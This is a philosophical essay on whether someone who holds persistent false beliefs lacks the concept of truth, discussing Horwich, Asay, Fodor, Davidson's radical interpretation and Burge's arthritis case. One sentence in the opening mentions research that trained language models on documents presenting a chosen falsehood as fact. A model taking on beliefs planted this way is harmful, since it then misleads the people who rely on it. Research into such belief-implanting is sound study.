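# Whether persistent false belief shows that a believer lacks the concept of truth

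## What it takes to have the concept of truth

The concept of truth is what a thinker needs to think of something as true or false. Philosophers disagree about who has it. Some say that any creature with beliefs does. Others say that having it requires using a word such as "true" in a certain way, or understanding that someone else can be mistaken.

The disagreement bears on how to describe people who hold many false beliefs, or beliefs that contradict one another, and keep them whatever evidence they meet. Researchers have also trained language models on documents that treat a chosen falsehood as fact, with results that at least resemble stubborn belief. Such a believer may lack the concept of truth, so that when she says "that's true" she does not mean what other people mean by it. Or she may have the concept and misapply it, much as someone who knows what a dog is may mistake a distant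 fox for one.

### The property, the concept and the word

Being true is, at least in a loose sense, a property that true beliefs have and false beliefs lack. The concept of truth lets someone think about that difference. English speakers use the word "true" to talk about it, German speakers use "wahr", and Spanish speakers use "verdad".

A person can have the concept of truth and know little about the property of being true. Water is H2O, but nobody could discover that by reflecting on the concept of water, which people had long before chemistry. Asay (2021), in *TRUTH*, reports William Alston's similar view that being true may consist in some correspondence with the facts, although the everyday concept specifies no correspondence. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, also distinguishes a theory of truth from a theory of what it is to grasp the concept, though he thinks that in this case the two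 more or less coincide. So a wrong theory of truth does not by itself show that the theorist lacks the concept. Philosophers have argued for centuries over what truth is, and most of them must be mistaken, but nobody infers that they cannot think of anything as true.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views: a concept is a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract meaning that a thinker grasps. The question about false belief arises on all three, provided that having a concept involves being able to think thoughts that contain it.

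A person may have a concept while being far from mastering it. Bealer (1998) says in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* that a person has a concept "nominally" if she has beliefs, desires or similar attitudes whose content includes it. She has it fully only if she also neither misunderstands it nor has gaps in her understanding of it. Someone who doesn't know whether a contract must be in writing can still believe that she has entered into one, so she has the concept of a contract despite the gap in her understanding.

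Misapplying a concept is different again, because it doesn't require any defect of understanding. A detective may fully understand what a murderer is and still accuse the wrong man for thirty years. Persistent false belief seems to be the same kind of mistake. Anyone who takes it as evidence that the believer lacks the concept of truth needs an argument, and that argument will depend on what having the concept requires.

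### What it takes to have any concept

Jerry Fodor, a longtime critic of the prevailing view of concepts, describes that view in *Having Concepts* (2004). On this view, having the concept of a tree means being ready to draw certain inferences, such as that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. For concepts closely tied to perception, such as red, it also means being able to sort things that are red from things that aren't.

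Christopher Peacocke worked out the inferential part in most detail. Ludwig's *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (1994) sets out Peacocke's treatment of conjunction, the concept that "and" expresses. A thinker has that concept if there is exactly one concept C for which she finds three steps compelling: from p and q, taken separately, to "p C q"; from "p C q" to p; and from "p C q" to q. She must find them compelling because of their form, without having derived them from anything else or needing to check them against anything else. Paul Boghossian has defended a related view of logical concepts, on which being ready to make certain inferences is part of having the concept.

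On Fodor's view, which Stainton and Viger (2000) quote from one of his books, to have the concept of a dog is to be able to think about dogs "as such". Nothing the thinker knows about dogs or can do with them is part of having the concept. Philosophers call this view atomism because, if it is right, having one concept never requires having any other.

Fodor's argument against the inferential view starts by asking which inferences determine a concept. If all of them do, then every belief a person has about trees helps to fix her concept of a tree. Since nearly everyone has some odd belief about nearly everything, no two people would share a concept or ever disagree. If only some do, the theorist needs a principled way to pick them out, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one. Inferential theorists will dispute that last claim, but the problem with counting every inference is hard to deny, and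 it already limits what false belief could show. Anyone who wants people to share concepts must keep the list of required inferences short, and a mistake about something off the list doesn't change which concept a person has.

A social view associated with Tyler Burge loosens the requirements further. On this view, which concept a person has depends partly on how her community uses the word, so a patient who says he has arthritis in his thigh may have a false belief about arthritis.

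Truth is an unusual case for all these views because it is more like "and" than like "red". Fodor allows that logical concepts presumably have no sorting condition, and *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) notes that even atomists tend to prefer an inferential account of them. If sorting red things is part of having the concept of red, a colour-blind person who cannot sort them may lack the concept. But if truth is a logical concept, being unable to sort true sentences from false ones is not the same kind of evidence that someone lacks it.

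### Horwich: accepting the equivalence schema

Horwich begins with what the word "true" is for. Suppose you trust Oscar's judgement about food, and he has just said something about eels that you didn't catch. You can't yet believe what he said, because you don't know what it was, but you can believe that what he said is true. When somebody tells you Oscar said that eels are good, you conclude that eels are good.

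The step works because of the equivalence schema, "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". Replacing "p" with a sentence gives one of its endless instances, such as "the proposition that eels are good is true if and only if eels are good". For Horwich, a speaker understands "true" if she is disposed to accept the instances that she can formulate, and if this disposition explains the rest of her use of the word. The concept of truth is what the word contributes to the beliefs of people who use it that way.

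The clause about explanation excludes rival concepts that agree with truth in many cases. One example is the predicate "is true and 1 + 1 = 2". Every instance of the schema still holds when this predicate replaces "is true", but someone who learns that the predicate applies to something can infer that 1 + 1 = 2, and the schema doesn't explain why she would. The schema is only part of the basic pattern for this predicate, whereas it is the whole pattern for "true". So a speaker's verdicts, however many, don't settle which concept she has.

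The account also does not require her to accept every instance of the schema in the end. Horwich allows that the inclination to accept an instance may survive even where the liar paradox overrides it. Bealer, for example, reports that the unrestricted schema still seems to him to hold, although he does not believe it.

Critics have questioned whether Horwich can explain how people come to accept generalisations about truth. People accept that every proposition of the form "if p, then p" is true, and it is not obvious how a readiness to accept instances one at a time could lead them there. Horwich adds a rule of inference that takes them from the instances to the generalisation. *A Deductive Solution to the Generalisation Problem for Horwich's Minimalism about Truth* (2023) defends a simpler solution, which reasons from a single instance treated as an arbitrary case. If neither solution worked,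 the schema would be too weak to account for the whole concept of truth. That would be a reason to require more of a thinker than Horwich does, though hardly to require accurate beliefs about a subject such as eels.

### Asay: any thought that can be true or false

Jamin Asay's account requires much less. He holds that having the concept of truth is being able to think propositional thoughts, meaning thoughts that are true or false. An example is the thought that snow is white, as opposed to a mental picture of white snow.

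Asay's main argument starts from what philosophers call the transparency of truth. You can infer something about snow from the fact that the sentence "Snow is white" is true, but not from the fact that it is three words long. Similarly, the belief that pandas eat bamboo and the belief that it is true that pandas eat bamboo are either both true or both false, and the same holds for every such pair. If only the second belief in each pair involved the concept of truth, the two would be different thoughts, and we would need to explain why they always match. Asay's explanation is that they are the same thought. If any sentence expresses a thought that requires the concept of truth, "It is true that pandas eat bamboo" does. So the plain thought that pandas eat bamboo requires the concept too, as does every other propositional thought.

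Asay concedes that equivalence alone does not prove identity. "Snow is white" and "Snow is white and 2 = 2" are true in the same circumstances but express different thoughts. The logic of "and" explains that equivalence, but he sees no comparable explanation when the addition is "it is true that". An opponent could accept the identity and argue that perhaps "it is true that" adds nothing because neither thought contains the concept of truth. Asay replies that deleting "true" changes what some sentences say. For example, "asserting a thought is presenting it as true" does not mean that asserting a thought is presenting it. This shows that the concept of truth contributes to some thoughts, but not that it is in the thought about pandas.

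To close that gap, Asay imagines a community whose language has no word for "true". Its members can agree with a statement only by repeating it, so they can't endorse something Smart said last night if they have forgotten what it was. But they could still be expert quantum physicists. They assert and deny things, distinguish description from make-believe, and hold that one should believe that there are electrons only if there are electrons. Given the sentences "Snow is white", "Snow is green", "Grass is white" and "Grass is green", they would pick out the two that describe the world correctly. Horwich ties the concept of truth to the word, so he has to say that these people lack the concept, which Asay finds implausible.

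He is surely right that they have the concept of truth. It is less clear that the example supports his account, because they do much more than think propositional thoughts. People who can sort sentences by whether they describe the world are already thinking about sentences and about success, and lack only a convenient word for it. A dog that believes there is a bone under the tree, if dogs have such beliefs, does no such sorting. The community is therefore good evidence that people can have the concept without the word, but much weaker evidence that merely having beliefs is enough to have the concept.

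If Asay is right anyway, persistent false belief doesn't show that a believer lacks the concept of truth. Nobody can have a belief, true or false, without the concept, so even a person with many false beliefs has it. This answer is simple because Asay claims only that anyone who thinks propositional thoughts has the concept. He leaves open that mastering it might take enormous practice.

### Recognising that someone else is wrong

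One proposal, which Asay credits to conversations with other philosophers, is that a thinker has the concept of truth once she can attribute false beliefs to others. This requirement falls between Asay's and Horwich's. Developmental psychologists test for this ability with false-belief tasks, in which a child has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do, and on the usual account children pass at about four. The proposal is appealing because to think that your brother wrongly believes the biscuits are in the tin, you must compare his belief with how things are, and that looks like using the concept of truth.

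Asay agrees that attributing a false belief requires the concept of truth, but he denies that everyone who has the concept can attribute false beliefs. He points out that children younger than four don't believe everything they hear, and that they can attribute beliefs to others when those beliefs match their own. On his account, they later become more skilled at dealing with other points of view. This is a good objection to the claim that the ability to attribute false beliefs is necessary for having the concept, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that anyone with the ability has the concept.

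### Why a false belief does not show a missing concept

Suppose that a woman believes that the museum is open on Mondays, and that it isn't. Suppose also that she uses "true" in the way that Horwich describes. Then:

1. She believes that the museum is open on Mondays.
2. She accepts that the proposition that the museum is open on Mondays is true if and only if the museum is open on Mondays.
3. So she judges the proposition true.
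4. The museum is shut on Mondays, so she has judged a falsehood true.

Her misuse of "true" follows from her having the concept and not knowing the opening hours. If she had believed that the museum was open but refused to call that proposition true, there would have been a reason to wonder whether she had the concept.

Let H be the hypothesis that the believer has the concept of truth, and let E be the observation that she calls the proposition true, given that she believes it. By Bayes' theorem, observing E multiplies the odds in favour of H by P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). P(E | H) is close to 1, and P(E | not-H) cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot be much below 1. Her calling a falsehood true when she believes it is therefore almost no evidence that she lacks the concept.

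The calculation takes her belief as given, but people without the concept of truth may be worse at correcting their beliefs. If so, the number and persistence of her false beliefs would be some evidence that she lacks the concept, whatever she calls them. This objection needs a reason to think that correcting a belief about a museum requires the concept of truth in particular. Asay's discussion of how people identify truths suggests that it doesn't. To find out whether it is true that snow is white, one looks at snow, without also comparing the proposition with a model of what truths are like. When someone keeps getting snow wrong, it is natural to look for the fault in her eyes, her informants, her memory and how she uses evidence about snow.

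### Two speakers and a hundred sentences

An invented case helps to separate being right from having the concept of truth. Two women, A and B, each believe 100 sentences, though not the same ones. Ninety of A's sentences are false, and she calls a sentence true exactly when she believes it. Ninety of B's sentences are true, but she calls a sentence true only when the mayor has said it. The mayor has asserted 40 of B's sentences, of which 36 are true and 4 are false, and B says the other 60 are not true.

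| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | 10 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts using the word "true" | 10 | 42 |
| Sentences that she both believes and calls true | 100 | 40 |

B's 42 correct verdicts are the 36 true sentences that the mayor asserted and the 6 false ones that he didn't. She knows far more than A, and more of her verdicts about what is true are correct. Yet B's use of the word "true" is the peculiar one, because sixty times she believes something and denies that it is true.

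On Horwich's account, A understands "true", provided that her verdicts come from a readiness to accept the schema, and B does not. B might still have the concept under another word, if she says "that's so" of whatever she believes. An inferential condition modelled on Peacocke's treatment of "and" would require the step from p to "it is true that p" and the step back. A takes both, but B refuses the first whenever the mayor has been silent. Asay would credit both women with the concept, because both have beliefs, and would attribute B's oddity to her vocabulary. The false-belief proposal cannot be applied to the table, because it concerns how A and B treat people who disagree with them. A will often tell a well-informed neighbour that he is wrong, and although she will usually be mistaken, she will be attributing a false belief to him. B may do the same just as readily without using the word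 "true".

Fodor would ask whether each of them can think of something as true, and would treat the hundred verdicts as at most evidence of that. B may have a stronger claim to the concept on the social view than on Horwich's. If she means to speak ordinary English and would accept correction from other speakers, she may have the common concept but misunderstand it badly. The accounts differ about B, but A's 90 errors are not a reason to deny her the concept on any of them as it stands.

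Better verdicts would not show that B has the concept of truth. If the mayor had asserted all 90 of the true sentences and none of the false ones, B would be right 100 times out of 100 in what she calls true, but she might still be thinking only of what the mayor has said. Fodor makes the same point with dogs. Even if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, thinking about Granny's favourite animals is not thinking about dogs as dogs. One test is to ask B whether snow would still have been white if the mayor had never mentioned it, and whether it would still have been true that snow is white. If she says yes to the first and no to the second, her use of "true" depends on what the mayor says.

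A needs a test as well, because her verdicts also fit the concept "what I believe". We can ask her about something on which she has no opinion, such as whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even. If by "true" she means true, she can accept that the proposition is true if and only if the number is even, and remain undecided about both sides. If she means "what I believe", she can't accept this and remain undecided, because she knows she doesn't believe the proposition and would have to conclude that the number is odd. Her past mistakes would work equally well as a test. Someone who says "I believed it yesterday and it wasn't true" has distinguished truth from belief, which is the sound idea in the false-belief proposal.

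### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that the believer follows the schema, but some errors are about truth itself. A person might sincerely say that the museum is shut and that it isn't true that it is shut, and stand by this when questioned. Ignorance of opening hours does not explain that. B comes close to such a case, and the disagreement about her shows how little people agree on when a mistake about a concept means that someone lacks it.

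Contradictory beliefs raise a different difficulty. Someone who believes both that the museum is open and that it is not open will, if she follows the schema, call both propositions true, as the argument predicts. But the schema also leads her to say that the first proposition is true and that it is not true. If she notices this and is untroubled, we may begin to doubt that calling something true rules anything out for her.

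There may be a limit to how much a person can get wrong. A has 90 false beliefs out of 100, but the example assumes they are about museums and snow, and she could hardly have such beliefs without many ordinary true ones about buildings and weather. If she got those wrong too, it would be unclear what her sentences were about. Donald Davidson argued that no speaker can be wrong about nearly everything, because having beliefs depends on a background of mostly true belief. If he is right, unlimited error would deprive A of the concept of truth only because it would leave her with no beliefs at all, including false ones.

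## A speaker who is wrong about nearly everything

An interpreter translating a language for the first time might compile a dictionary according to which one speaker is wrong about nearly everything. As she translates him, he says that it is raining when the sky is clear, calls snakes birds, and says that the sea is on top of the mountain. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought she should conclude that her dictionary is bad, rather than that the man has an extraordinary number of false beliefs. If no better dictionary is possible, Davidson thought, the man has no beliefs at all.

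Davidson held that no speaker can be wrong about nearly everything, and he based this view on how anyone could find out what a speaker means. He argued separately that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of truth. If he was right on both counts, no believer can be wrong about nearly everything and also lack the concept of truth.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

In what Davidson calls radical interpretation, an interpreter must work out what a speaker means without knowing beforehand what he believes or what any of his words mean. Pritchard (2013) explains in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism* that Davidson held it to be a necessary truth that such an interpreter could make sense of any sentence that has content.

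The interpreter wants a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Davidson took the form of such a theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Glanzberg's *The Concept of Truth* gives the stock example of what the theory should produce: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. When the quoted sentence is foreign and the rest is in the interpreter's own language, she can learn much of what the foreign sentence means from such a statement. A language has infinitely many sentences, so she can't write out a statement for each one. Her theory instead starts with what each name refers to and what each predicate applies to, and adds rules for combining them. Tarski could assume that he already had correct translations, but the interpreter can't, because she is still trying to find them.

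The radical interpreter's evidence is that the speaker holds certain sentences true on certain occasions, which she can often tell before she understands the sentences. But what he holds true depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. In *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, Stoutland describes a man who stands in front of a bus and says "That is a big truck." He may have mixed up two words, or he may think the bus is a truck. Another English speaker could ask him, but the radical interpreter has to work out both his meaning and his belief from what he holds true.

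Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady, as far as possible, while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent, and mostly right by her own lights about the things around them both. This assumption is the principle of charity. She then works in three stages:

1. She looks for sentences that nearly everyone always accepts or always rejects, and for patterns of inference. From these she identifies the words for "and", "not" and "all", and tells names from predicates.
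2. She turns to sentences that people accept at some times and reject at others, such as the sentence for "it is raining", and matches them with changes in the surroundings.
3. She interprets the remaining sentences, including those on which the speakers disagree, with the help of the words she has already learned.

She can revise any of this later, including her judgement that he held a particular sentence true.

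### When every sentence comes out false

Suppose the speaker accepts the sentence "Tavo" on 20 dry days and rejects it on 20 wet ones. If "Tavo" means it is raining, he has been wrong on all 40 days. If it means it is dry, he has been right on all 40. The first translation also makes his errors very hard to explain, because he would have to be excellent at detecting rain to be wrong about it so reliably. The interpreter therefore has good reason to prefer the second translation, and that reason doesn't depend on kindness to the speaker.

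Now suppose that he accepts "Tavo" on 10 of the dry days and 10 of the wet ones. Either translation makes him right half the time, so neither is better supported than the other. His acceptance of the sentence carries no information about the weather. Unless something else connects "Tavo" with the weather, we have no reason to think that he is talking about the weather, and therefore no reason to think that he is wrong about it.

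The interpreter can't remove every error by changing her dictionary, because the same words turn up in many sentences. If the man at the bus stop uses "truck" for trucks on all other days, translating his "truck" as "bus" would make one sentence true and dozens false. It is better to say that he made a mistake, and it counts as a mistake about trucks because he uses the word correctly on the other days.

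In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson (1975) concluded that before something can become the subject matter of a belief, "there must be endless true beliefs about the subject matter". In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) gives the example of someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake. She must believe, for instance, that a snake is an animal, has no feet and is smaller than a mountain. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, and she can lack many of them. But if she says that "snakes" have feathers and two legs and sing at dawn, she probably has true beliefs about birds and an unusual word for them. If what she says fits nothing, and her behaviour doesn't connect the word with anything either, we can't say what she is wrong about.

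Donald Davidson held that a belief can be about something only if the believer has many true beliefs about it. He wondered whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they believed none of what we believe about its place in the solar system. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected to tying subject matter to true belief in this way, and he seems to be right. Ancient people stood on the earth, ploughed it and pointed at it, and those relations are enough to make it the thing they were wrong about. They must have had some true beliefs about the ground under their feet, but they didn't need a roughly correct theory of what the earth is.

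### The omniscient interpreter

Charity requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely right by her own lights, and her own lights may be poor. Two people who share the same false beliefs could understand each other perfectly well. Davidson accepted that this can happen, but not that it could be the normal case. To show why, he imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. The argument goes as follows:

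1. To understand a speaker, an interpreter must find him largely consistent and correct by her own standards.
2. An omniscient interpreter could understand him by the same method.
3. So she would find him largely correct by her standards.
4. Her standards are objectively right, because all her beliefs are true.
5. So the speaker is largely correct.

Pritchard collects several objections. Michael Williams questioned the second step, arguing that someone who already knows what causes every utterance has no obvious need to assume that speakers are mostly right. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton argued that Davidson's argument works only if the interpreter exists. If she doesn't, the argument shows only what she would find in a world that contained her, and that world may differ from ours.

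Kirk Ludwig replaced Davidson's omniscient interpreter with one who is wrong about most things. If she can understand the speaker only by agreeing with him about most things, then most of his beliefs must be false. The two arguments have the same form but contradictory conclusions, so Davidson needs a reason to allow the first interpreter and exclude the second. Anyone who has such a reason already knows that massive error is impossible and does not need the omniscient interpreter. In 1999 Davidson wrote that he regretted introducing the omniscient interpreter, and that if he could make his case with her, he could make it better without her.

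The better argument depends on what causes beliefs. In the simplest cases the interpreter takes a belief to be about whatever systematically causes it, and Davidson holds that the belief really is about that thing. As Eelink (2014) puts it in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, the conditions that typically cause a perceptual belief are the conditions under which it is true. If dry weather regularly makes the speaker accept "Tavo", he can't be wrong every time he accepts it.

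Any belief has many causes, however. When someone sees a snake, light from the snake strikes the eye and the eye sends signals to the brain, and one could take the resulting belief to be about any of these causes. Davidson's answer is triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Their thoughts are about the object, rather than the light or the signals, because the object is the cause their responses share.

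Critics have tested this on a brain in a vat that a computer feeds experiences exactly like ordinary ones. If beliefs are about their regular causes, the brain's beliefs are about events in the computer and are mostly true. Williams found little comfort in this, because the brain would presumably not think it was thinking about a computer. McGinn held that an interpreter should start from how things look to the subject. If he is right, massive error is possible, because the brain believes that there is a tree in front of it and is wrong about this and nearly everything else. But the brain would call its belief about the tree true for the same reason as anyone else who believes there is a tree there, and nothing in the example suggests that it lacks the concept of truth.

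Barry Stroud objects that this kind of argument shows at most that we must regard beliefs as mostly true, not that they are. The objection is serious if Davidson aims to refute the sceptic, but it matters less for deciding how to describe a believer. If nobody could be in a position to describe someone as wrong about nearly everything, nobody could cite such error as evidence that the person lacks the concept of truth.

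Stroud also thought the stronger conclusion would be unwelcome, because it would make the truth of our beliefs, taken together, depend on our believing them. Davidson can fairly reply that, on his causal account, the weather helps to determine what the speaker believes, and believing that it is dry doesn't make it dry.

### Humanity and knowledge instead of charity

Richard Grandy proposed a replacement for the principle of charity in 1973. Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter should make a speaker intelligible by attributing to him beliefs and desires connected to one another and to the world much as her own would be in his place. Grandy imagines that Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man drinking a martini is out in the garden, and he is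 a philosopher. An interpreter who wanted only to maximise the number of Paul's true beliefs would say that Paul is right about the man in the garden. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would say that Paul is wrong about the man he can see, which is plainly the better description.

Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter can attribute a great deal of error to a speaker, provided the error makes sense. A man whose family has lied to him since birth, for example, may be wrong about history, geography and his own parents. But if the speaker who says "Tavo" on dry days has normal eyes and skin, we cannot make sense of his believing that it is raining on every dry day and on no wet one. The principles of humanity and charity therefore both rule out attributing this belief to him, and Davidson's argument depends most on speakers of this kind.

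Timothy Williamson has proposed that interpreters should maximise the knowledge they attribute to people. Suppose a man who thinks he can read people's lives in their faces looks at a stranger and forms twenty beliefs about her, all false. By coincidence, all twenty are true of another woman, whom he has never met or heard of. Maximising true beliefs would favour the absurd interpretation that he is thinking of the other woman. Maximising knowledge favours the interpretation that he has twenty false beliefs about the stranger, because he can see her and could know a good deal about her, whereas he is in no position to know anything about the other woman.

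Both proposals improve on a principle that only counts true beliefs. They make it easier to say that someone is wrong about many things, which weakens Davidson's inference from massive error to the absence of beliefs. But they don't support the conclusion that such a person lacks the concept of truth, since a man with twenty false beliefs about a stranger can think each of them true.

### Malcolm's dog and the role of surprise

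We can use radical interpretation to work out which beliefs a speaker has, but not whether he can think of a belief as true or false. Davidson argues that every believer can do this, and he starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve and barks up at the oak, so anyone watching would say it thinks the cat is there. If so, the dog has a false belief, and a persistent one if it barks all afternoon.

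In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? The barking doesn't settle the matter, and it is hard to see what else the dog could do to settle it. Davidson conceded that considerations of this kind don't prove that the dog has no beliefs. His main argument concerns what a believer must understand about error:

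1. To have a belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be false.
2. To understand this, it must have the concept of belief.
3. The concept of belief includes the concept of objective truth, because a belief is something that may be true or false whatever the believer thinks or wants.
4. So whoever has a belief has the concept of truth.

Davidson treats surprise as evidence that someone has the concept of truth. Suppose a man believes that there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door, finds no dragon and is surprised. On Davidson's account, he notices that what he thought differs from what is so, so he now has a belief about his earlier belief, namely that it was false. Nobody could be surprised in this sense without already having the concept of truth, so Davidson doesn't claim that surprise explains how anyone first gets it.

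Davidson contrasts the man at the closet with an earthworm that eats poison. From our point of view the worm has made a mistake, but it hasn't taken the poison for something else. The poison just caused it to eat. Murphy, in course notes titled *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of male wasps that try to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. A man deceived by a plant in this way would have a false belief about what he was embracing, but Murphy suggests that the wasp has no belief at all. Davidson would say the same of Malcolm's dog unless it could find out that it had been wrong about the oak. Running to the maple when the cat miaows would not be enough, because a guided missile also changes course.

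This argument is consistent with the argument against massive error. Anyone who is wrong about something has a belief, and anyone who has a belief has the concept of truth. Asay also reaches the second claim, by a different argument. On Davidson's view, a speaker whose errors had no limit would lack the concept of truth only because he would have no beliefs or concepts at all.

The weak point is the first premise. That a belief can be false doesn't imply that the believer must understand that it can. A two-year-old who says "I goed" has made a grammatical mistake without having the concept of grammar. Davidson replies that he means mistakes from the creature's own point of view, but his critics dispute that only creatures that can recognise their own mistakes have beliefs. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds this argument unconvincing, although he thinks Davidson's other arguments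 reveal something about how far thought requires language. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) finds Davidson's defence of his premises too compressed to be convincing.

Davidson offers a reason for the premise. A machine could seek out sunny places and put on sunglasses without believing that the sun was shining. He argues that before we credit a creature with that belief, it should show that it understands what it is for the sun to be shining, and that it can do so only if it can also believe falsely that the sun is shining. This is a good reason to require believers to be capable of error, but a weaker reason to require them to have thoughts about their own errors.

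### Three meanings of "concept of belief"

Davidson also held that only creatures with language can have the concept of belief, so that animals without language have no beliefs. He thought that we acquire the contrast between belief and truth by communicating with others, though he admitted he didn't know how to prove that there is no other way. Adina Roskies (2015), in *Davidson's Master Argument*, restates his reasoning in three premises: any creature with attitudes such as hope or fear has beliefs, any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief, and any creature with the concept of belief has language. She then distinguishes three possible meanings of "the concept of belief".

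| What having the concept of belief involves | Does every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to attribute false beliefs to others | Not if the usual tests are right, because two-year-olds have beliefs and fail them | Not if newer tests are right, because infants seem to pass them |
| Being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others | Davidson gives no clear argument that every believer must | Probably not |
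| Understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be | Perhaps | No |

Her evidence for the first row includes two- and three-year-olds who say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It would be strange to deny that these children have beliefs. For the second, she cites primates that approach food only when a dominant animal cannot see it. For the third, she cites infants and monkeys that look longer at outcomes they did not expect, which she counts as surprise.

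Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. Pompe-Alama, in the commentary *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, supports this charge and questions the second premise. A thinker may need the concept of belief to recognise that she has a belief, since that is a thought about her own mind, but it isn't clear why she needs it merely to believe that the ball is under the bed.

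The charge damages Davidson's view of animals, but much of it is aimed at the claim about language. Whether false belief shows that a believer lacks a concept depends instead on whether every believer understands that the world can differ from how she takes it to be. Roskies allows that every believer may understand this. She suggests that a child who compares what she sees with what she pictured, and trusts what she sees when the two differ, has a concept of reality in this sense.

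That sets the standard very low. A robot vacuum cleaner that updates its map when it hits a chair also gives its sensors priority over its stored picture of the room. Davidson foresaw such cases, remarking that an animal might build up a map of its surroundings without grasping that this was a map, or that it could be wrong. If this kind of updating is enough for the concept of truth, Malcolm's dog may well have the concept. If it isn't, the infant may lack the concept too, and Davidson still has to explain why the infant can't have beliefs.

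A grown man who says "I thought the cat was up the oak, but I was wrong" is an easier case, because he meets both the low standard and the high one. He doesn't have to be willing to say this about every belief he has. A man who insists for thirty years that the cat is still in the oak may have been surprised by many other things, and Davidson requires only that he understand what it would be for a belief to be false.

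### How much error is possible

Davidson says that most of our beliefs can be false, and immediately warns that the remark is "dangerously ambiguous". He means that most of our beliefs, taken one at a time, could be false, not that most of them could be false together. In the same way, any runner in a race may finish in the slower half, but most of the runners can't all finish there.

Turning this into a percentage would be a mistake. In the earlier example of the two speakers, A had 10 true beliefs and 90 false ones. Suppose she also accepts every sentence of the form "T or F", where T is one of her 10 truths and F one of her 90 falsehoods. All 900 of these sentences (10 × 90) are true, so she now has 910 true beliefs out of 1,000. If she had instead added the 900 sentences of the form "T and F", which are all false, she would have 10 true beliefs out of 1,000. Her opinions about museums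 and snow are the same in both cases, but her score is 91 per cent in the first and 1 per cent in the second. Davidson thought that counting thoughts makes little sense, because anyone with a few concepts can combine them endlessly.

Which beliefs are false matters more than how many. Davidson says his belief that it is raining today contributes almost nothing to the content of his other beliefs about rain, while his belief that rain comes from condensing water contributes a great deal. He thinks some beliefs do much more than others to fix what we are thinking about, but he doesn't think there is a sharp line between beliefs that fix it and beliefs that merely concern it.

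This leaves room for a great deal of error. A could be wrong about the opening hours of every museum in the country, because she would still know what museums, doors and Mondays are. An astrologer can be wrong in everything he believes about the planets' influence on people, because he has ordinary true beliefs about people, birthdays and lights in the night sky. Chemists once had a theory of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Their theory was still about something, because they were right about much of what happens when wood burns and metal rusts.

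Errors about what a thing is cast more doubt on what a speaker means than errors about where it is or what it is doing. If a man is wrong about where every snake in the country lives, his false beliefs are still about snakes. But if he says that snakes are not animals, have no bodies and have never been alive, his interpreter has a reason to ask what he means by "snake".

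## People who reject what seems true by definition

People sometimes deny what they could find in any dictionary, or what looks like plain logic, and everyone else still takes their words at face value, though an interpreter may wonder what a man means by "snake" if he says that snakes aren't animals. The woman who was wrong about the museum's opening hours accepted the equivalence schema, so her mistake about the museum explained her mistaken use of "true". We can't give that explanation when someone rejects part of the schema or says something about truth that seems wrong by definition.

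### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years. The man believes that arthritis stiffens the joints, that there are several kinds of it, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. He tells his doctor he is afraid that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

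It is natural to say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. If he instead had a private concept that covered both the disease in his joints and the ailment in his thigh, then what he told the doctor was true. In that case the doctor did not contradict him, and it is hard to see why he gave anything up.

Burge next imagines the same man with the same physical history in a different community. He has the same pains, hears the same words and makes the same remark to his doctor. In this community, however, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the kind he thinks he has in his thigh. The word doesn't mean arthritis there, and he has no other word that does, so Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis. He believes something else, which may well be true. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so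 the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

The usual explanation is that the patient means to use the word as other people do, and defers to those who know more about what it applies to. His reaction to the doctor is good evidence of this deference, but it doesn't give him the concept. Burge points out that if the patient had died as soon as he first voiced his fear, his beliefs would still have differed between the two communities.

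A more stubborn patient might reject the correction, and we need to know why before we can tell whether he is still talking about arthritis. If he says that the ailment in his thigh is the same disease and that doctors have drawn the line in the wrong place, he disagrees with them about arthritis. If he says that he uses the word in his own way and doesn't care how doctors use it, he is probably talking about something else.

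### A student who says that truth is whatever each person believes

Suppose a student says in a seminar that truth is whatever each person believes. She seems to be as wrong about truth as the patient is about arthritis. On her way home she finds that the last train left at 11.10, and she says, "I was sure it was 11.40, but that wasn't true." According to her theory it was true, at least for her, all evening. But when she isn't theorising she uses the word "true" as other people do, so she is best described as having the concept of truth and a false theory about it.

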